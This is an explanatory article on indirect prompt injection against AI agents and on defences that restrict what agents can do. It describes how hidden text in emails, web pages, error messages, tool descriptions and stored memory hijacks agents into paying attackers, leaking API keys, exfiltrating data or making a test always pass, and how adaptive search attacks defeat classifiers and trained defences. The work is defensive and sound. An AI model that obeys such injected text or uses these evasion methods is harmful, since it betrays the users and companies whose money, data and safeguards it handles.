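# Indirect prompt injection against AI agents, and defences that control what the agent can do

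## How text that an agent reads can redirect what it does

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools (search a mailbox, open a file, make a payment) and read their results until it has finished a task. Much of what an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written, such as emails, web pages, shared documents and the description line of a bank transfer. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in untrusted content to make the agent serve the attacker's goal instead of the user's. The attack does harm through the agent's effects, which are changes or disclosures outside the model, such as a payment, a sent message, a deleted file or a fetched web address.

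### An assistant that pays invoices

In an invented example, a small company's office assistant is an agent that can read email and files, fetch web pages, send email and pay invoices. One morning an employee asks it to pay that day's supplier invoices. One email in the inbox contains a real-looking invoice for 4,200 euros from a supplier the company already pays. The sender, an attacker who owns account B, writes that the supplier's bank account has changed from A to B.

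Invoice fraud is old and works without an AI agent. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated the chief executives of the target companies, attached a fabricated invoice, and asked accounts-payable staff to pay nearly $50,000. When an agent handles email, a fraudster can try to deceive the agent instead of a person, and some now do. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists an invoice-fraud campaign from October 2026 that added text aimed at email agents. According to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, the invoices were for about $88,000 each and went mostly to financial controllers. The visible message was an ordinary lure for a person, while invisible text instructed any agent working in the mailbox to forward the message, with its PDF, to an accounts-payable address.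 When Sublime Security tried the message on several models, some did not mention the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the trick and recommended reporting it.

### The agent loop

To see how an email can steer a payment, it helps to follow the assistant through its loop. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the general form, which for the invoice request looks like this:

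1. The conversation opens with a system message, in which the developer gives standing instructions (whom the assistant works for, how it should handle invoices). The software also supplies a description of each tool and its parameters.
2. The user's request follows: pay today's supplier invoices.
3. The model generates either an answer in plain language or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it requests a search of today's email. The model itself executes nothing. Ordinary software parses the request and then carries it out or refuses.
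4. The software appends the tool's result to the conversation. The invoice and the note about account B now sit in the history, word for word.
5. The software sends the whole history back to the model, which generates the next step. That may be another tool call, such as a payment of 4,200 euros to account B, or a final answer to the user.

The last three steps repeat until the model produces its final answer.

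Each time round, the software turns the history into a single string, which the model receives as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Special markers show where a system message, a user message or a tool result begins. Developers train models to give the system message priority over the user's messages and to treat tool results as information rather than commands. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the model's response to them is a learned habit. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that such labels "do not create a hard security boundary". Developers also can't simply stop tool results from influencing what the model does next, because an assistant has to act on the contents of the invoice to pay it.

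*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much role markers affect the way four open-weight models internally represent a text's role. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to predict the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. They then took 200 real conversations and put the user-style text inside the tool marker, as happens when an attacker writes a command into a web page. The classifier gave "user" a probability of 76–88% and never gave "tool" more than 20%. If the marker alone had determined the role the models represented, the probability of "user" would have been near zero.

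The more strongly a model internally registered an injected command as user text, the more often the attack worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. The four models probed were mid-sized, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. Training provides some resistance. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, all but one of the models ignored a plain injected command in at least 98% of trials. The markers and the training make attacks less likely to succeed, but the text of a tool result can still act as a command.

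### Direct and indirect injection

The first prompt injections to attract wide notice came from users. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage into French, would print a taunt instead if the passage told it to. GPT-3 still printed the taunt when he added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain such tricks. A day after Goodside's first examples, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and pointed out that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string.

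That was direct injection, in which the attacker uses the application and tries to override its developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where an agent will come across it and may never touch the application. The victim is a user who made an honest request. Greshake, Endres and colleagues described indirect injection against real applications in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023, when companies had just begun connecting chatbots to search engines and mailboxes. They found that instructions on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because whoever wrote the text could influence which other programs the model called and how.

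These attacks can be very cheap. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on the assistant of Bunq, a European digital bank. The tester sent a customer €0.02 and put the injected text in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked for recent transactions, the assistant fetched that description along with the rest and delivered a phishing message inside the bank's own app. The test was a proof of concept with no reported victims, described by the security vendor that did the work. Attackers have also tried this on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text written to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

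### Why SQL injection had a cure

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that web developers had by then largely learned to prevent. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a query. A visitor can then type a quotation mark, which ends the customer's name early, and add their own command after it. The database receives a single string with nothing to mark which part the programmer wrote, so it may run the visitor's command and delete a table.

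Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder, such as `select * from users where username = ?`, and supplies the visitor's text separately. This fixes the query's structure in advance, so the database treats the text only as a value, and nobody has to recognise it as malicious. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) draw the general lesson that engineers beat SQL injection and related attacks by changing the structure of the system, after attempts to spot bad input had failed.

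Willison at first hoped for a model with one input for instructions and another for data. One of OpenAI's models already had two such inputs, and injections placed in the data input still worked. Within days, he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had no idea how to beat the attack reliably. By April 2023 he considered the two-input solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

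The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equivalent fix. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can make it treat a piece of text as a value. A language model uses all of its input in the same way, to predict the next token. Narisetty and colleagues note that SQL has a formal grammar, which a parser can use to separate code from data, and that English has nothing comparable. The sentence "please use account B from now on" may be an order, a quotation or a piece of news, and its form doesn't show which.

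This argument concerns how present models work, and David C says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Researchers are looking for ways around the problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* mentions separately typed regions of the input and training that makes labels affect the model's behaviour, and Ye and colleagues think that a robust defence would need role boundaries that persist inside the model. Such work could make injected commands much rarer.

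A model that treated the email in the example purely as data could still copy account B into the payment and lose the 4,200 euros. The email only needs to contain a false statement about a bank account, because the command to pay came from the user. Similarly, a parameterised query prevents a value from being run as a command, but it does not check whether the value is true.

### The confused deputy

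David C proposes a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run the company's compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write in a system directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the output file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

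Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to keep the two apart. He proposed giving programs a single object, called a capability, that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would then save debugging output using only a permission that the customer held.

The office assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. The company gives it the power to pay, but the account number comes from a stranger who has no such power. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and focus on safeguards in ordinary deterministic code that limit what the system can do.

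He also repeats a simple rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This works well for an assistant that only summarises a stranger's email, but it is too strict for one that handles invoices. The sender of an invoice has no right to move the company's money, so an assistant that had read the invoice could no longer pay it. Paying it requires a stranger's data and the company's authority in the same transaction, and most of the difficulty in securing such an agent comes from tasks like this.

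### Recognising the text or checking the action

Detection means trying to recognise malicious content and remove, flag or ignore it. Mediation means checking each action the agent proposes against rules before it happens, whatever text led to it.

A detector that examines the invoice email has to tell a fraudulent notice of new bank details from a genuine one, and the two can be identical word for word. Where an attack does need telltale wording, attackers can rephrase it endlessly. Mediation instead checks the tool call that the model has just generated, in this case a payment of 4,200 euros to account B. Narisetty and colleagues accordingly describe injection in agents with tools as "an authorization problem, not a content problem". The application is a natural place for the check because, as Costa and colleagues point out, it ultimately executes each tool call or declines to.

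In the example, the code that receives the tool call could look up the supplier in the company's own records, find account A, and hold the payment. It would do so however persuasive the email was, and even if the model's output gave no hint that anything was wrong. It would also hold a payment to an honest supplier that had changed banks, until someone at the company confirmed the new account and updated the record.

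## Listing who can write to the agent and what it could be made to do

The company in the example can check payments against its supplier records only because someone realised that the assistant makes payments and that strangers can influence where the money goes. Many agents have less obvious routes from a stranger's words to a harmful action. Whoever secures an agent can look for them with an inventory:

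1. List every source of text the agent reads, and note who outside the organisation could put words there.
2. List every effect the agent can cause. Fetching a web address counts, because the address itself can carry data to whoever runs the site.
3. Look for effects that write to a place the agent later reads, and add those places to the sources. If the office assistant could edit the supplier records, a stranger's email could lead it to change them, and the next payment would rely on the altered record.
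4. Take each source together with each effect and ask what a stranger who controlled the source could gain or damage. Mark the pairs where the answer matters.

### Sources and sinks

Security engineers call this source-sink analysis, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how the company applies it to ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sinks include sending information to a third party, following a link and using a tool. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer's software caps refunds no matter how convincing the story is.

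In 2025, outside researchers reported to OpenAI an email that could make ChatGPT send an employee's name and address from the user's mailbox to a public web address. The email read like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, with a short list of tasks. Along with routine items, it told the assistant to find the employee's details and submit them to a supposed compliance system at that address, and said the assistant had full authorisation to do so. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for anything about their new employee process.

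The source here was an inbox that anyone can write to, and the sink was a request to an outside website. Between the two, the agent used the victim's access to the mailbox. The user's broad instruction also helped the attacker, because an email about employee records matched what the user had asked the agent to find.

A company can't stop strangers from writing to it, so OpenAI put a safeguard on what ChatGPT sends out. Software called Safe Url tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. When it detects this, it either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. OpenAI reports that most attacks of this kind fail earlier because the trained model refuses.

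Injected text can do damage without dictating a whole action. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that it can change which tool the model selects, the arguments the model supplies, or how the model interprets earlier results. The inventory therefore has to list each action's arguments as well as the action itself. For a payment, these are the payee, amount and date, and for an email, the recipients, text and attachments.

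### The ways in

**Email** is open to anyone who knows or guesses an address. **Web pages** reach the agent through searches and links, and attackers can manipulate search rankings to make their pages more likely to be read. Reputable sites may also carry text written by strangers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public contest that included a scenario in which attackers wrote the comment field of a single product review, which a shopping assistant read while preparing a review for its user. An attack counted only if the assistant made the malicious tool call and gave the user no hint of it in its answer. Even a site that carries only its owner's text can change hands if its domain registration lapses.

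**Documents** are easy to misclassify because people tend to list them by where they are stored. If an employee saves a supplier's contract in a company folder, the supplier is still its author.

**Code repositories** contain source files, comments, documentation and issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can file on many public projects. Another scenario in the contest used an injection in a project's documentation, disguised as a task for contributors, to try to get a coding agent to make a test always pass. If the agent complied, the company's developers would lose a safeguard without knowing it, although no data would leave the company.

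**Tool descriptions** reach the model before the user's request does. This is harmless when a company writes its own tools, but many users now connect tools from several suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Each supplier then writes part of the model's input. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a malicious description steered the model's choice of tool, and the tool's replies supplied further instructions.

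**Tool results** should be listed separately, even when the same text could reach the agent another way. Fu and colleagues gave a coding agent exactly the same malicious text in three ways, keeping the task and project unchanged. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded 2.2% of the time when the text was in an ordinary file, 57.8% when it was in a log, and 97.8% when it was returned as an error message after the agent took an action. GPT-5.4-mini followed the same pattern, with the success rate rising from 8.9% to 93.3%. Agents need error messages to fix their work, and they routinely act on the advice in them. A low success rate for attacks through files is therefore little evidence that an agent can safely use a service run by an outsider.

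**Stored memory** can carry an injection into later sessions. Some agents save notes, and an instruction or false fact among them can take effect weeks later, during an unrelated task. The notes are only as trustworthy as the least trusted text the agent had read when it wrote them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) listed poisoned memory among four ways research teams had broken agents within about ten days that July. Fu and colleagues showed a similar effect with project files, where a hijacked coding agent wrote the malicious text into a new file, which then influenced a freshly started agent.

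### Injections on live websites

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for injections on the public web. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that gathers 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They looked for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives, as SecurityWeek described. Many pages matched only because they were research papers or security articles about prompt injection.

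The real injections included pranks, attempts to influence search rankings, helpful guidance for AI systems and text meant to keep them away. A few aimed to steal data or destroy files. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's team as seeing no significant number of advanced attacks. However, a summary on daily.dev gives a 32% rise in malicious detections between November 2025 and February 2026. The search probably missed many injections, because it left out social media and relied on known patterns. Such patterns are a poor guide to text like the restructuring email, which contained nothing resembling a classic override.

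The two campaigns that Zscaler described, which Mascellino reported that July, were clearly criminal. In one, attackers raised the search ranking of a site that posed as the documentation for a Python library. In text invisible to human visitors, they told coding agents that buying a $3 licence key would fix an error, and gave steps for paying the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested the site on its own agent with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them.

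The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did when Zscaler supplied the genuine site as a reference. As with the invoice, having a record that the attacker had not written helped.

An agent that only approves or rejects things still needs an entry in the list of effects, because other people or programs act on its verdict. In March 2026 Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the first injection it had seen that was meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

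### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb identify dangerous combinations without a full inventory. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make such an agent fetch the private data and send it out.

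Willison's example is a tool that connected agents to the code-hosting service GitHub. An attacker could file an issue on a public project. After reading it, the agent would look up information in the victim's private repositories and could then publish it in a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" include a similar demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page that looked like an integration guide contained text in a one-pixel font, which led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by visiting a malicious site.

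By June 2025 Willison had seen attacks of this type on 14 products he could list. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Users who combine tools themselves have no vendor to fix such flaws for them, and adding one tool can complete the trifecta.

The invoice fraud doesn't fit this model. The attacker wants 4,200 euros and has no need of any private data. Willison acknowledged the gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), writing that the trifecta covers only the theft of data, and welcomed a broader rule from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these properties in a session:

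- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" covers payments, deletions and edits. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants human supervision or another reliable check. Meta intends the limit to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that an attacker wants to use to steal the contents of an inbox. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or give it no access to real data. A third design lets it read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The office assistant has all three properties, and its equivalent of the third design is a payment tool that pays only accounts already in the company's records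 and refers every other payment to a person.

Willison objected that Meta's diagram of the rule labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, even though an agent can do harm with those two alone. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and one of the people who wrote the rule explained that an agent without access to sensitive systems should be able to change only things that don't matter, such as those in an isolated test environment. This answers the objection, but developers still have to decide which systems matter.

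Checking each session separately can also miss an attack that spans several. An agent could read a stranger's email and save a note on Monday, then use the note to make a payment on Tuesday. Each session would satisfy the rule if the developer forgot to count the note as untrusted input. Meta also notes that people may approve an action without reading the warning, and that the rule does not prevent misinformation in the agent's answer. For example, the office assistant could tell an employee that the supplier had confirmed account B, and the employee might then approve the payment.

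Both rules also describe an agent as a whole. They can show that a design needs more protection, but to write the check, an engineer still needs to know which source could influence which argument of which tool call.

### When the target writes everything the agent reads

Companies also use agents to scan or test computer systems for security holes. The list of sources then has one entry, the target system, because everything the agent reads comes from it, including error messages and file names. A criminal who runs the target, or has already broken into it, can therefore control all of that text. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) hid an injection in the line of text that a remote-login service sends to identify itself, and an ordinary network scanner passed the line to the agent.

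Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, demonstrated the danger on CAI, an open-source framework for security-testing agents. Their agent fetched a page from a malicious server and treated a disguised command on it as evidence of a vulnerability, even though CAI had marked the page as data. The agent then decoded the command and prepared to run it, which would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine. The researchers stopped the agent before it did so, less than 20 seconds after first contact. All 14 variants of the attack worked until the researchers added four layers of defence, which stopped them all.

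Much of the other evidence comes from researchers who want to use this weakness against criminals' agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that adds fake services that are easy to break into to a real machine. When an agent breaks into one, which is good evidence of hostile intent, Mantis puts an injection in the service's reply, hidden from human readers. Depending on the setting, the injection leads the agent either to give the defender access to the attacker's machine or to explore an endless tree of fake folders.

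Pasquini and colleagues tested three attacking agents on three deliberately easy targets, with ten runs per configuration. The agents broke into the undefended targets in 6 to 10 runs out of 10. With Mantis in place, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis sabotaged them in about 95% of runs. Injections written to look like the next step of the break-in worked better than orders to ignore previous instructions. The models were from 2024 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates are out of date.

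Newer models resist fixed traps far better than older ones. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried six common tactics, including planted injections, on six recent models. On average, the tactics affected fewer than a fifth of the agents' steps. They then built a decoy that generates consistent new files and records as the agent explores. Across 60 pairings of an attacking model with a vulnerable web application, no agent compromised the real target in three attempts. Almost 90% of the agents' reports of success relied on evidence from the decoy. A hostile target could mislead an honest tester in the same way, so somebody has to confirm an agent's findings by other means.

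Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, tested whether a website could trick agents into revealing their secrets. They tested eight publicly available agents, each with two models and three runs per model. A fake part of the website claimed that privileged access required an API key, the credential a program uses to identify itself to a paid service. Some agents fetched the key for their own language model and submitted it as part of the attack. The trap captured keys in 18.8% of runs, all from two of the eight agents. One of them, CAI, gave up its key in five of six runs, although it instructs its model to inspect a target's responses for malicious content. Like the invoice email, the trap relied on a false statement that fitted the agent's existing task.

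Three of the agents that did not leak their keys, all running Claude models, recognised an attempt to harvest credentials and refused. Another, Strix, runs its attack tools in an isolated sandbox that cannot reach the key, so the key would have been safe even if the model had complied.

The design of Strix suggests how to handle a source list that nobody can shorten. A testing agent can run on a disposable machine that can reach only the target and holds no credentials, since the only sure way to keep a secret from a hostile target is to keep it off the machine. Restricting the network still leaves one sink open, because every request to the target goes to the potential attacker. Even harmless-looking requests can disclose something. For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that, for example, demand a written change record before they release credentials.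 About 90% of the time, the team could tell which of 15 models an agent was running from what it wrote and declared, without any injection.

### The inventory for the invoice assistant

The office assistant reads text from more sources than the morning's inbox. The table assumes that it also keeps notes between sessions, that an outside firm supplies its payment tool, and that only accounts staff can edit the supplier records. Nearly every pairing of a source with an effect is dangerous, since any text that reaches the model can influence any tool call. But the likelihoods differ a great deal, because anyone can send an email, while only the payment tool's supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, can alter the tool's description. The company controls the list of effects, which is much shorter than the list of sources.

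| Source | Who outside the company can write to it | What a payment could do | What a sent email or fetched address could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and attached invoices | Anyone | Pay account B, or pay a fake invoice | Forward private correspondence to the attacker |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Pay a bogus fee | Disclose invoice details in the address of a link |
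| Shared files | Whoever first wrote the file | Pay an inflated amount | Send a confidential file to a stranger |
| Description of the payment tool | The tool's supplier | Replace the payee on every invoice | Copy each invoice to the supplier |
| Replies from the payment tool | The supplier, and anyone whose text the replies repeat | Pay twice after a false error message | Send account details to a fake support address |
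| Stored notes | Anyone whose text the assistant had read when it wrote them | Pay account B next month | Copy future invoices to the attacker |
| Supplier records | Nobody, as long as the assistant cannot edit them | No route for an outsider | No route for an outsider |

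## Judging how far filters and trained resistance can be relied on

The inventory for the invoice assistant shows that a stranger's email could influence a payment. One response is to leave the assistant's tools unchanged and try to stop malicious text from working, either by filtering it before the model reads it or by choosing a model that has learned to ignore injected commands. The newest models are good at ignoring such commands. 鲍's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives results from the GPT-6 system card, the document in which OpenAI describes how it tested the model. GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT users received in October 2026, scored 97.13% for robustness to indirect injection, and GPT-6 Luna, the free version, scored 95.80%. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios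 with its strongest safeguards switched on.

Whether a company can let such a model pay invoices depends on how these defences work and who attacked them in the tests.

### Four ways to stop the text from working

The usual filter is a classifier, a second and often much smaller model that reads incoming text before the agent does. Its developers train it on harmless text and known attacks to score how closely each new text resembles an attack. Software then withholds or flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also more harmless text. A classifier requires no change to the agent's own model, so a company can add one to an agent it already runs.

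To use delimiters, the developer puts distinctive markers around the email in the prompt and tells the model that anything between them is data. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the email, so that the last instruction in the prompt is the user's. Both techniques rely on behaviour the model has learned, as the built-in role markers do.

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of the text a model reads. The developer's system message usually comes first, then the user, then tool results. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. According to 鲍, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% and Luna 99.79% on OpenAI's test of this ability. A hierarchy helps when an email orders the assistant to disregard its user. It helps less against the invoice fraud, because a false account number doesn't conflict with the user's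 request to pay.

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while it is still learning and reward it for resisting. Anthropic placed injections in simulated web content and rewarded Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when they were written to seem authoritative or urgent. OpenAI trained a separate model as the attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how this model improved through self-play, in which attacking and defending models learn by competing. OpenAI then used the attacker's injections to train GPT-5.6.

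### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

Developers of such defences have often reported attack success rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that many of these results reflected weak tests. Some developers had replayed a fixed list of old attacks, while others had run a generic attack program without adjusting it to the defence. The team attacked twelve published defences, using knowledge of how each one worked and a large computing budget. Ten of the defences dealt with prompt injection, and the other two mainly addressed jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model.

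In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best candidates to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrote promising texts. In the reinforcement-learning version, the program updated the attacking model itself after each round of scores. A third version used gradients, which estimate how small changes to a text would alter the target model's output, but these attacks were less reliable. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

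Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting, which uses delimiters, and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's stock attacks, but both let through more than 95% of the search attacks. One successful attack told the agent that it had to complete extra steps before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the malicious steps appear to be part of fulfilling it.

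Models trained to resist injection did no better. Stock attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while search attacks succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Most attacks on these trained models imitated a system message. The developers of both had trained them on attacks prepared with existing methods. Nasr and colleagues point out that the same failure had occurred in image recognition, where adversarial training gave meaningful protection only if developers optimised fresh attacks against the model throughout its training.

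The search attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. After each attempt, the attacking program received the classifier's confidence score. Many of the texts that got through looked harmless. One was a message about a supposed new company policy that required staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a particular file. A classifier strict enough to block that message would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

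The last two defences depended on something the attacker supposedly didn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't return the key. The attackers beat it by presenting their own task as a variation on the legitimate one. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the tool results rather than the user's request. An attack program given this design produced a text telling the model to drop the malicious steps if it was only summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time. Without the design, the program still succeeded 76% of the time, because it found by chance texts that worked only in the first run.

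On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

The attackers had advantages that a criminal emailing a company would often lack, such as unlimited attempts and, in some tests, access to the detector's own scores. Rates for different defences are also not comparable, because the researchers mostly kept each developer's original test set-up. But a near-zero success rate for stock attacks is poor evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker, and stacking several filters did not fix the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

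### Detecting a lie without the context

The message about deleting a file illustrates a wider problem with filters. Some vendors sell "AI firewalls", which sit between an agent and the outside world and classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary. OpenAI argues that these don't usually catch fully developed injections, because they resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. Recognising such an injection is then as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

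The restructuring email that OpenAI published claimed to follow up on materials that the recipient had flagged in a meeting the previous Thursday. The recipient would know whether that meeting took place, but a filter could not determine this from the email alone. The same is true of the notice about account B.

A developer can give the filter more information, such as the calendar, past correspondence or the supplier records. This can work well, as it did when Zscaler supplied the genuine DeBank site for comparison. But once a filter compares account B with the account on file, the result depends mostly on that record rather than on the wording of the email. The company could make the same comparison when the assistant proposes a payment, when it would have only one account number to check instead of all the claims in a mailbox.

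A more intelligent model might notice lies that a small classifier misses. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says this won't always be feasible or affordable. Intelligence helps when a story is implausible or inconsistent, but it doesn't give the model facts that appear nowhere in what it has read.

### Ten thousand alarms for ten attacks

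A second problem with filters is that most of their alarms can be false, because malicious messages are rare. Suppose a large company's agents read a million messages, ten of which are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious messages but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On average, it would catch 9.9 of the ten attacks and flag about 10,000 honest messages, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

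In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of honest messages that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* as low as one in 100,000, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on *f*. Even a perfect detection rate would barely change it. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one honest message in 100,000.

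If a person spends a minute on each alarm, it takes about 167 hours to find ten malicious messages, and the reviewer will probably stop reading carefully long before finishing. If software deletes the flagged messages instead, the company loses 10,000 legitimate ones, including some invoices. A small company that receives 200 emails a day would have a tolerable two false alarms a day, but real attacks would be just as rare among its alarms.

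False alarms matter less when their consequences are mild. In Anthropic's browser extension, the software adjusts Claude's behaviour when a page is flagged. An office assistant could similarly lose access to the payment tool while handling a flagged email, so a false alarm would delay an invoice but not lose it. Trained models also produce false alarms. According to 鲍, OpenAI noted that its models sometimes mistook obstacles in a test for injection attacks.

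The 99% detection rate in this example is much less dependable than the 1% false-alarm rate. People who write honest emails have no reason to change them because of the filter, so a false-alarm rate measured on past mail should stay fairly accurate. But an attacker who can buy or imitate the filter will rewrite a message until it passes. The search attacks beat three classifiers more than 90% of the time, which implies a detection rate below 10%. If ten malicious messages were as well crafted as those, the company's filter would catch about one and still raise 10,000 false alarms.

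### The case for trained resistance

Tests on models from 2025 or earlier are a limited guide to what the large developers have built since, and the progress is substantial. In Anthropic's browser test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards. For Opus 5, its successor, the figure was 3.70%. (Both figures are for models using extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting.)

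Anthropic also reports results on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which uses 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they had worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. The chance within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the browser result, but noted that OpenAI had said the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, says resistance to indirect injection improved again, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

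Training methods have also moved closer to those that worked in image recognition. GPT-Red keeps searching for new attacks as the models it attacks improve, so the defending model learns from more than a fixed set of attacks.

Real attackers work under worse conditions than the researchers did. As Anthropic notes, they usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and each attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. Most of the injections Google found on the public web were simple, so a model that resists nearly all simple attacks stops most of the injections an agent meets in ordinary use.

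Trained resistance also helps against attacks that rules about actions cannot stop. When an injected product review leads a shopping assistant to recommend a worse product, the agent only writes text, so there is no payment or message for a rule to block. Rules also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to list, whereas a model trained to resist strange requests may stop an attack nobody foresaw.

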